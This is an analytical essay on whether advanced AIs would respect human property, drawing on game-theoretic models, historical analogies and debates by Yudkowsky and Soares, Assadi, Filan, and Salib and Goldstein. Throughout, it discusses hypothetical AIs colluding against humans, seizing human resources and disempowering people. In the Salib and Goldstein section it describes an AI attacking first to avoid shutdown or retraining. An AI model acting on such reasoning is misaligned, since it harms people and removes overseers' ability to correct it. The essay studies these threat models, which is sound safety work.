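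The strong may also leave out the weak because the strong talk to each other more. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a hypothetical tribe that two rival colonial powers have visited. The tribe makes a reasonable offer to help one power trap the other in return for protection and a share of the gains. But the rivals meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe. Before the tribe's next meeting, one power hints at the offer to win a point in another negotiation. The other grows suspicious and makes a better offer. The two powers divide the territory, though they still hate each other, and the tribe loses because it missed most of the bargaining.

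AIs that could exchange thousands of messages while a person read one would have the same advantage. The story is plausible, but rivalry between stronger parties has sometimes protected a weaker one. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies. Humans might hold a similar position among rival AIs, but only while the AIs distrusted each other more than they wanted what humans had.

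### When seizing property pays

A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Hume, Hart nor Yudkowsky and Soares put the matter this way. An AI that cares only about its own gains will seize a piece of property if

G > r + pL

Here G is what the property is worth to the AI, and r is the loss the victim can impose on the AI by resisting or retaliating. L is what the AI would lose if every other AI stopped dealing with it, and p is the share of other AIs that treat the seizure as a breach and stop dealing with it.

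Suppose G = 100, L = 300, and the owner is a human who can impose a cost of only 5. The AI seizes the property if 100 > 5 + 300p, that is, if p is below about 0.32. If nearly all the other AIs regard taking from humans as they would collecting eggs, p is close to zero and the AI gains about 95.

Now suppose the owner is another AI, which can inflict a loss of 80, and all the others would treat the seizure as a breach. The first AI has no more scruples than before, but it refrains because its total loss would be 80 + 300 = 380.

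The strong AI's own defences would not have been enough to deter a robber, who would gain 100 and lose only 80. The strong AI also needs a rule, but it doesn't need many others to uphold it. If only a tenth of the other AIs joined the boycott, a robber would lose 110 by robbing the strong AI, which is more than the gain, but only 35 by robbing the human. Weak owners need wide support for their claims, and the argument for exclusion gives AIs no reason to provide it.

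The outcome for humans therefore depends mostly on r and p. Trade could help deter a seizure if the AI would lose a useful supplier. AIs might also treat theft from humans as a breach because they feared setting a precedent that others could later use against them, or because they cared about humans for their own sake.

A little strength may also be worse for humans than it first appears. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to watch for attempts to build a rival superintelligence. Suppose an AI plans to seize resources from humans a hundred times, and would lose 5 units of its own resources to resistance each time. It would gain by using fewer than 500 units beforehand to make resistance impossible. To deter such an attack, humans would need a way to retaliate that would survive the first strike, as nuclear powers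 have with missiles on submarines.

### Whether AIs could inspect one another

Retaliation and boycotts come only after a breach. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could do better by inspecting one another's minds for honesty beforehand. If that proved hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or build a joint successor that represented their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part, because people couldn't propose a trustworthy design for such a mind or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

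If people asked a friendly AI to check the design for them, they would have to know that this AI was trustworthy, which is the problem they started with. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* similarly argues that if people could verify an AI's values, they could build one that shared theirs and wouldn't need to play hostile AIs off against each other.

Another question in the essay is why AIs that had solved this problem would offer humans a place. Suppose two AIs would split 100 units equally. If they admitted humans as an equal third partner, each AI would get about 33 units instead of 50. The AIs would gain from this only if excluded humans could destroy more than 33 units. Humans who could destroy only 10 would have little hope of bargaining for more than 10.

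Nobody has shown that AIs can inspect each other's minds in this way. The closest experiments use computer programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The players reach a "program equilibrium" when neither could do better by replacing its program after seeing the other's.

Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both players cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the other player's program defects too, and the player that switched gets only 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, even though they play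 only once and nobody can punish them later.

This trick is fragile, since an extra blank line in one program would break it. Programs that try to predict what the other will do have often failed as well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models seem to be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also reports that the same reasoning leads to defection when the opponent's policy is hidden and to conditional cooperation when it is readable.

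These results support the idea that transparency can create trust, but a program that a model submits is much easier to read than the model itself. The program also determines the model's moves in only one game, so a model that submits an honest program in one game could submit a dishonest one in the next. Humans can submit programs too, so their disadvantage would come from being worse at reading complicated ones.

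For now, humans have better access to AI minds than AIs have to one another's. A developer can examine a model's internal workings, whereas an agent from a competing company usually sees only the messages it receives. The signatures that agents used in July 2026 helped show who had sent a message, but not whether the sender would keep its word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that agents still have trouble treating each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. AI is improving quickly, so these limits are weak evidence about what much more capable systems could do. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AIs test each other while one tampers with its own records, and human scientists can't tell which to believe.

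AIs may not need to inspect one another to cooperate at humans' expense. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents divided a network's capacity in one game and acted as competing firms deciding how much to produce in another. They tended to cooperate when a game had several rounds and they could all gain, though the results depended on the model and the instructions. Cooperation in the production game raises prices for customers, as it did among the simulated pricing algorithms.

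### What humans hold at the outset

Humans currently own nearly everything and control the police, the armies and the computers that AIs run on. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would protect people for long. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey whichever options the mice pick by running over a marked board. They predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, because the arrangement is so far out of line with what each side can do. Nobody could say exactly when the mice would lose power or what government would follow.

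That is surely right about mice, but mice could do nothing to prepare, and the human residents were already far more capable than them when the city opened. People still have time to decide what AIs learn, which systems AIs may control and whether to build more capable AIs at all. In the earlier example, if humans could impose a loss of 150 on the AI, it would leave their property alone even if no other AI objected.

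But r may fall, because people lose the means to resist AIs as they hand over more factories, weapons and computer security to them. An AI that wanted human property could obey the law until the cost of taking it dropped below 100, and then take it. Its good behaviour until then would not show that it considered itself bound. Humans' early advantage would protect them later only if they used it to influence what AIs wanted, or permanently kept some power.

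Weak people have sometimes kept valuable possessions that stronger people could have taken. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday, and nobles who could easily have pushed him aside governed in his name for about fifteen years. But in 1483 the twelve-year-old Edward V lost the throne to his uncle within three months. A child king was safe while enough powerful adults found the rule of succession useful. They also knew that he would grow up and remember who had served him. Humans could not count on ever becoming as powerful as AIs, so AIs might not have this second reason to protect them.

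### AIs that care about humans

The inequality describes an AI that wants only its own gain. Hume thought people would owe kindness to the helpless creatures he imagined, and AIs that learned from human writing might feel a similar obligation, or at least act as if they did. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested treated humans fairly when they believed a human was present.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes that no AI cares about humans for their own sake. One reader objected that AIs with some regard for humanity might form a coalition around it, with the rest allied against them. The objection has some force because not every AI would need to care. With the numbers above, an AI would stop robbing humans once about a third of the others refused to deal with it. But those AIs would have to keep giving up profitable business over thefts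 that didn't harm them, which takes more than mild sympathy.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a little caring would probably take the wrong form. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, much as humans who love nature might still remove the most painful parasites from it.

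Yudkowsky and Soares are right that kindness can go badly wrong when the giver has a different idea of what is good. But most of their examples involve an AI that decides what is good for people and leaves them no way to refuse, whereas members of a society could object to unwanted care. An AI that cared about consent might therefore give people enforceable claims without first working out what a good human life is. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that caring about consent is also a narrow target, and that nobody knows how to make sure training hits it.

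### What gentle usage would be worth

An AI that cared only slightly about humans would be more likely to look after them than to respect their property. Suppose humans own property worth 100 to an AI but need only 2 of it to live comfortably, and the AI values their comfort at 3. It would leave them the 2 and take the other 98. If humans could reduce its gain by only 5 and no other AI objected, the AI would still gain 93, so it would leave them everything only if it valued their ownership itself at 93 or more.

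Even a small share could leave humans with a great deal. If AIs expanded the world economy a millionfold, a ten-thousandth of it would be a hundred times what everyone produces today. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs with even a minimal regard for humans would not let them die out or live badly if preventing it took almost no resources and was completely safe. Humans could be treated this way indefinitely, but they would never regain control of their future. Many people might prefer such a life to their present one, at least in material terms.

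Those two conditions may be hard to meet together. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that rapid industrial growth might kill people by default, for example by boiling the oceans. AIs would then have to change their plans to keep humans alive, and humans would die if the AIs didn't value their survival enough to do so. AIs would also be safest keeping people who had no weapons and no means of building a rival AI, so people would have to give up whatever strength they had left to become easy and safe to look after.

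Hume gave an example in which kindness failed. Europeans in the Americas, he wrote, imagined themselves as far above the inhabitants as people are above animals, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". But he also thought that although men had greater force when united, women could usually gain a share in the rights of society by winning over individual men and so breaking up the men's alliance. If he was right, humans might become members of a society of AIs without matching their strength, provided enough AIs were attached to particular people and would break with other AIs for their sake.

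## Whether fear of setting a precedent would protect human property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that humans could keep their property without matching the strength of AIs or relying on their kindness. He thinks AIs that own property under the same law as humans would be afraid to seize human property, because doing so would make their own less safe. If he is right, many AIs would treat robbing a human as a breach, which would raise p in the earlier inequality. Daniel Filan questioned him about the argument in February 2026 in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI safety research. Assadi has a commercial interest in AI development continuing, because he is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI developers simulated tasks for training their models.

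Assadi imagines a future in which AIs do all the work that matters and can earn wages and own things, while humans live off land and shares. Unlike Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, his argument does not depend on AIs wanting human labour.

### Alaska and war communism

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion, and divide it among themselves. They could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would win any war over it. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they have will work and invest less, so even the winners would find less to buy.

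He cites Russia as evidence that this can ruin an economy. Between 1918 and 1921, under the policy of war communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, as his essay mentions, and the wars must explain part of the collapse.

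A bigger problem with applying the Russian case to AI is that the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. A peasant who expected to lose the surplus had good reason to sow less. In Assadi's scenario, humans would have no output to cut, so the economy would suffer only if the AIs that did the work also became afraid.

### Owners who expect to become obsolete

Filan doubted that fear of setting a precedent would stop AIs from taking human property. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but AIs could distinguish owners who do something useful from owners who do nothing, and rob only the second group. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a greedy AI holds back for a different reason, which is that people who expect to be robbed will produce less for it to take. That would not protect people who have no output to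 withhold.

Assadi replied by imagining several tiers of AI. Humans are the least capable group, followed by the "A" AIs, the "B" AIs and the "C" AIs, which are the most capable. The A AIs still have jobs, but they can expect newer systems to replace them one day. They will then be in the position humans are in now, with savings but no job. If AIs have already established that anyone who stops working can have their property taken, the A AIs will lose their savings under a rule they helped to make. Assadi says such a rule is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

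An example with invented numbers, which neither Assadi nor Filan uses, shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose an AI owns property worth 200 and would get 10 as its share of what humans own. Suppose also that the precedent raises the AI's own risk of losing everything by d. The AI gains from the seizure only if

10 > 200d

The AI breaks even when d is 5 percentage points. If d is 10 points, it expects to lose 20 and should object. If d is 2 points, it expects to lose 4 and should consent.

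Richer AIs should tolerate less added risk of losing their property. An AI with property worth 1,000 should object to any increase above 1 percentage point, while one with only 20 should tolerate any increase below 50 points. This supports Assadi's proposal to let AIs accumulate property, since an AI that owns nothing has no property to lose from a bad precedent.

The size of d depends on how other AIs interpret the seizure. The victims would be both idle and human, so AIs could take the new rule to be "the idle may be robbed" or "humans may be robbed". Suppose the first reading would raise an AI's own risk by 20 points and the second would not raise it at all. The AI should object if it thinks the first reading has more than a one in four chance of prevailing, because a quarter of 20 points is 5, the threshold for objecting. But if AIs can draw a line at "human" and all expect it to hold,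 robbing humans would not raise their own risk.

### A line at "human"

Assadi calls the general security of property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that parties keep to because each expects the others to. He considers three other focal points that could replace it: property only for a single superintelligent AI, only for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs. He thinks the last is unlikely to replace it, because people could divide the world along countless lines and most such divisions do not lead to war, let alone extermination. Some coalitions might include both humans and AIs. He thinks a split between humans and AIs would become more likely if humans denied AIs any rights, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

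*On Owning Galaxies* takes the opposite view. It accepts that many AIs might uphold one another's property, much as countries benefit from international law, but argues that humans would not be parties to the agreement. Protecting all AIs but no humans would have one great advantage for AIs, since no AI could lose its protection by becoming obsolete.

Assadi alludes to Martin Niemöller's poem "First they came..." to show how such lines can move. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. Persecution spread further than he had expected, but he saw the danger only when it was close to him. AIs that were equally slow would object too late to save human property.

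The English monasteries are a closer parallel, because many people at the time thought monks were idle. Parliament dissolved the smaller houses in 1536, the larger ones were gone by 1540, and in 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. So the seizures spread, as Assadi would predict, but mostly to other Church property. The gentry who bought much of the land felt secure enough in their ownership that Parliament, when Mary I restored Catholicism, reunited with Rome only after getting assurances that they could keep it. Chantry priests had reason to worry in 1536, but most landowners did not. By analogy, a seizure of human property would most threaten the AIs closest to obsolescence, which would also be the weakest.

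They would also have to act together. An AI that expects the others to rob humans whatever it does will face the extra risk anyway, so it may as well take its 10. Fear of the precedent gives A AIs a reason to want the seizure stopped, but each would prefer to leave the work of stopping it to others.

### AIs that stay useful

Assadi raised the possibility that some AIs might never become obsolete, because engineers could keep upgrading them, and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought this would be harder, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify and keep records of how they trained it, while brains did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi suggested that a digital copy of a human mind would have many of the same advantages as an AI. The copy would only need to be good enough to keep up, even if it were harder to upgrade. Such copies would also make it harder to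 draw a line between humans and AIs, because AIs would have to decide whether a mind running on the same kind of computer as their own was one of them.

The C AIs may have nothing to fear in any case. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate, because the AIs below them might respond to the seizure with something like a general strike. Even if the C AIs could survive a strike, they would have to pay more for the others' labour. Filan imagined a workforce of 60% C AIs and 40% lesser AIs, and thought the C AIs would also be tempted to seize the lesser AIs' computers and run more C AIs on them. Conquerors of Alaska would not have this temptation, because they could not turn the land into copies of themselves.

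Assadi had two replies. First, computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing seizure could threaten to destroy the data centre they ran on. Second, if small, cheap AIs are always the best choice for simple jobs, the C AIs would only have to build new ones after a seizure. Filan expected owners to protect very valuable computers better, and both agreed the question was open. The second reply seems stronger because it does not require anyone to carry out a suicidal threat. But both replies mainly explain why C AIs would spare lesser AIs, and they apply to humans only if the lesser AIs think that an attack on humans threatens them too.

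Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI, or a tightly coordinated group of them, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and can do without it. In his essay, he estimates a 5–10% chance of an explosion in which AI software rapidly improves itself. He told Filan that he would put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

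### Better coordination and the treatment of animals

AIs might also leave humans behind by becoming much better at cooperating. Filan suggested that language and trade gave humans an ability that animals lack, and that AIs might gain a further ability that humans lack. For example, an AI might accurately simulate a possible business partner to see whether it would commit fraud. AIs that could do this might deal only with one another.

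Assadi replied that the leap might never happen, and that humans might be able to join in if it did. If only some AIs made the leap, those left behind would have the same reason to object as the A AIs. He also argued that people who share a property system can differ enormously in sophistication. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand how Amazon is organised.

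The ice cream seller is safe largely because the police and the courts would stop Amazon, and he can vote for the government that runs them. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, makes a similar comparison with retired people, who receive roughly 20% of the income of an American earning six figures. Most workers pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. A reader replied that this arrangement would protect humans only if they kept great influence over the state, and that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power. The objection also applies to Assadi. Retired people vote and have children who work, so their safety is poor evidence of what would happen to owners with neither advantage.

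People's treatment of animals seems to be a clear case of a stronger group ignoring the precedent it sets. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, and that if they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan answered that many animals seem to understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing either. Filan pointed out that the precedent argument depends on the strong worrying about someone stronger, not on how the victims behave. By that argument, people ought to spare pigs for fear of how AIs will treat people.

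Assadi then argued that most people have never thought about being judged by AIs, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought about it a lot and most still eat meat, though vegetarianism is probably more common among them than in the general population. Assadi conceded that perhaps he should become vegetarian again.

This exchange counts against Assadi's argument, because it concerns people who expect more capable successors and still do not change how they treat the weak. They may doubt that future AIs would pay attention to what people eat. A AIs could have the same doubt about C AIs. A precedent is dangerous only if those who come later pay attention to it, and C AIs that wanted the A AIs' property might take it even if no one had robbed humans first.

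### Taking some of the property

Humans could also lose property by means short of total expropriation. Assadi contrasts two American policies towards Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which might require a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees adopted the farming and a government similar to the American one, but Andrew Jackson broke the treaties and took their land anyway. Assadi considers this a mistake even on selfish grounds, because tribes further west no longer had reason to trust American offers, and the wars against them became more costly.

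Filan pointed out that Jefferson's plan also took land. Assadi agreed that it was economically rational, though he did not call it just. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, but he regards this as very different from AIs killing everyone. That distinction is fair, but his argument then gives much stronger reason to expect that AIs won't exterminate humans than that humans won't lose most of what they own.

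The Cherokee case also fits poorly with the claim that seizures frighten other owners. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners had little reason to think the state would take their land next. The people who learned to distrust the United States were mostly other tribes, who were already outsiders. Similarly, AIs that broke their agreements with some humans might lose the trust of other humans but keep the trust of other AIs.

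Filan had a different worry about precedent, that one breach could lead to many. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. If there are 100 such AIs and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%, and after that the rest have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have had a hard time policing Jackson.

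AIs could also take property without obviously violating property rights. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that advanced AIs could find legally binding ways to get people to sign everything away. If AIs controlled a legislature, they could tax farmland heavily, which would hardly affect AI owners because they do not need food. A family that paid a 5% annual tax in land would have less than 8% of its original land left after fifty years. Neither method would give an obsolete AI much reason to think that its own property would be taken next.

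### British settlers in Tasmania

Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which a stronger group clearly gained by taking everything from a weaker one. It is a serious counterexample because the colonists kept property rules among themselves while dispossessing the inhabitants. He thinks humans and AIs would be different because the technological gap in Tasmania was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a property system. He also writes that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

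Historical accounts cast doubt on that last claim. Relli's *Colonialism in Tasmania, Australia (What You Should Know)* (2025) reports that between 6,000 and 8,000 Aboriginal people, in up to 100 clans, lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. The Black War lasted from the mid-1820s to 1832. It killed hundreds of Aboriginal people and more than two hundred colonists and soldiers, according to Christensen's *The Black War in Tasmania (1824-1832)* (2026). The University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) describes a verbal treaty between the governor and a leading chief, Mannalargenna, under which his people would leave for an island in Bass Strait and the government would take on a duty to care for them.

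Historians disagree about the treaty. Henry Reynolds argued that the government failed to honour its spirit, while Keith Windschuttle denied that the Tasmanians were politically capable of making a treaty at all. The number of massacre deaths is also disputed, although Ryan notes in *The long shadow of remembrance* that historians widely regard the war as one of the best documented on Australia's colonial frontiers. Assadi told Filan that the Tasmanians were basically extinct apart from a small mixed population, but Relli describes their descendants as an integral part of Australian culture.

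If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanian case weakens Assadi's argument more than Assadi's own version of it does. The Tasmanians could make an agreement, but they had no way to enforce it. The colonial government also took part in the violence, along with unruly settlers. The governor paid for parties that attacked Aboriginal people in districts intended for settlement, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story, and a large military operation called the Black Line swept through parts of the island.

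The colony had something like Assadi's tiers. Many of its people were convicts, who had few rights and could have taken the government's treatment of the Tasmanians as a warning. Instead, some convicts helped kill the Tasmanians. However, a convict could serve out a sentence and acquire land, and could never become Aboriginal, whereas an A AI does expect to become idle. Weak members of a society can apparently feel safe while it robs outsiders, as long as they cannot become outsiders themselves.

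Assadi's point about a shared property system therefore matters most, and he has better evidence for it. AIs that had spent decades holding shares and signing contracts under human law would have far more to disrupt than the colonists did. But the Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties with the United States and farmed much as their neighbours did.

### Whether AIs would prefer inclusive rules

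A related claim is that AIs would choose property rules that cover as many owners as possible because such rules, like a currency, become more useful as more parties accept them. Humans would then be included even if no one cared about them. But a new user makes a currency more useful only by bringing something to trade. Humans who did no work could offer AIs only what they already owned, which AIs could seize instead of buying.

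The difficulty of excluding humans may be a better reason than fear of setting a precedent for property rules to include them. After decades of shared ownership, a pension fund for humans might own a tenth of a company and AIs the rest, while other AIs managed property for human families. Anyone who wanted to seize the humans' property would have to separate it from the AIs', and AIs whose own claims depended on a human's would have reason to object.

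Governments have managed such sorting, however. In 1917 the United States created an office to take over property owned by its wartime enemies, and the following year it auctioned the American business of the German company Bayer. The German owners had held it under the same law as everyone else, yet Americans kept trusting that law. Mixed ownership would probably make a seizure slower and more expensive, which could be enough to prevent it if humans owned only a small share of the economy.

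Robin Hanson made an early case for shared law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, where the locals' values matter less than whether they respect your property. He thought humans could do well if the robots used the same law with humans as they used among themselves. But a law that AIs wrote for their own purposes might differ from the one they used with humans.

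Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for a community of AI agents, in 40 sessions with six model families. Common provisions included a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and special protection for vulnerable agents, which fits Assadi's expectation that AIs would want security for the weaker among them. Provisions about humans appeared only when the prompt called for them. This is unsurprising, since the task was to write rules for AIs, and a single model played all the characters in each session. But AIs that drew up property rules to settle disputes among themselves would have much the same task, and they could leave humans out unintentionally.

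## Whether trade, exit and legal rights would make humans members

Assadi's argument relies on what AIs would fear from one another, so it does not require human labour to be worth anything. Humans who still had something to sell would be protected more directly, since an AI that robbed them would lose a supplier. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs a few legal rights could start such trade before AIs become too strong. Thompson (2025) considers what humans could still bargain with after that in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*.

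### Why attack pays without legal relations

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals from the companies that own them. Under present law, the company may switch off or retrain such an AI at any time. The company has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40% of its goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to attack first. The police and the government would take the company's side, so the AI also has reason to disable them.

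By an attack, Salib and Goldstein mean anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, that includes retraining the AI as well as shutting it down. They give each side these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

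If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects them to ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

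The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They assume that war destroys wealth but that a side that attacks alone still gains. The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out any rules that AIs might follow among themselves.

### Why a right not to be harmed does little

The obvious remedy, forbidding owners to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, would still let them make it work for them all day. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with this rule, an AI that obeys gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting an obedient AI, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. Neither side gains by changing course, so humans keep exploiting the AI and it keeps obeying rather than going to war.

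But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. The 1,500 and the 3,500 come from dividing the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a one-sided attack. If such an attack gained them only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe the promise. Humans would have to give something up to protect AIs, so they would always be tempted to withdraw the protection later. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would have a further reason to attack while they still could. This seems the better objection, and it applies equally if the positions are reversed. If much stronger AIs promised not to harm humans, keeping the promise would mean giving up whatever they could gain by breaking it, and humans would have little reason to rely on it.

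### How small contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts with each other. A contract not to attack each other would not work, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Under an ordinary contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Corporations already have the rights it would need, which are to make contracts, to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

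Without a court, a single sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers, and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps the bargain, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If a court can make the cheat compensate the victim, those last payoffs become 2 each, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

Each side gains only 3 from a sale, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but they can trade many times and fight the war only once. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for longer than that, neither gains by attacking the other.

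Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier gains, and say that including one would generally just mean more sales. With enough impatience, however, no number of sales is sufficient. If each sale is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000. How strict this requirement is depends on how often the parties trade. With daily sales, the value of trade could fall by nearly 20% a year and still be enough to keep the peace, but with one sale a year it could fall by only 0.06%. The discount also has to cover every reason trade might stop, including the chance that AIs will no longer need anything from people.

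Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side has to trust the other to choose it. Suppose trade would bring each side 6,000 in the long run. An AI would still do better to attack unless it thought humans were at least 50% likely to trade. If trade were worth 10,000, a one in six chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for humans to take all the value of their work. Giving up some of that value would be more believable than a promise. This is sensible, though the AIs that humans later need to reassure may be quite different from the ones they treated well.

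Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities, and each side could hurt the other. The evidence therefore supports the proposal for AIs of roughly human power, the kind Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind, but we can infer little from it about far more powerful AIs.

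While such an arrangement lasted, humans and AIs would share courts and could hold each other to the same rules, so humans would be members. Humans would have founded this society, though, and AIs would be the newcomers. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, and they take no firm view on whether AIs should vote. The AIs would be in much the same position as a foreign company, which can sue a customer who doesn't pay but has no say in who writes the law.

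### What the law allowed in late 2026

AI systems had none of these rights in the United States in late 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise them as legal persons, meaning parties that can hold their own rights and duties. Four states have also ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed.

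Since 1 May 2024, Utah has barred governmental entities from granting artificial intelligence legal personhood or recognising it as a legal person (Utah Legislature, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). The same ban covers animals, plants, bodies of water and weather. Under the definitions adopted with it (Utah Legislature, 2024), personhood includes the rights of persons other than individuals, so the ban seems to cover the limited, corporate sort of status that Salib and Goldstein want, as well as anything like human rights. In Tennessee, the word "person" in the state code no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine, a change that the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to 28 April 2026.

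Other legislatures have considered similar measures. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would do much the same. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A later legislature can repeal such laws, so the article overstates their effect when it describes them as closing the question permanently. A court might also strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional.

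The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. It also notes that the laws do not address whether AIs may run a corporation. An AI in Utah might therefore be able to trade through a company it managed, much as in the A-corp proposal. But if the company's human owners could take all its earnings, the AI would have little reason to value the trade, so trade would do little to keep it peaceful.

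Caution about granting these rights is reasonable, because an AI that could own property might accumulate enough wealth to dominate people, and a company might avoid responsibility for harm by blaming its AI. Still, Buzan considered mutual recognition the decisive step towards a society, and these states have forbidden their own governments to recognise AIs.

### AIs too strong to punish

Thompson starts with an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and cares nothing for people. The AI buys its zinc if a government can punish theft at a lower cost than the theft would impose. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and looks for other reasons it might not take everything.

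Let S be what the AI gains in the first year if it takes all the zinc, and s what it gains in each year after that. Let T be what it gains each year if it takes only part, where T is less than S but more than s. A gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1.

Suppose first that other AIs, equally strong, rule nearby. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI therefore does better to take only part if

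T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5, giving up 40 this year to avoid losing 40 in every later year.

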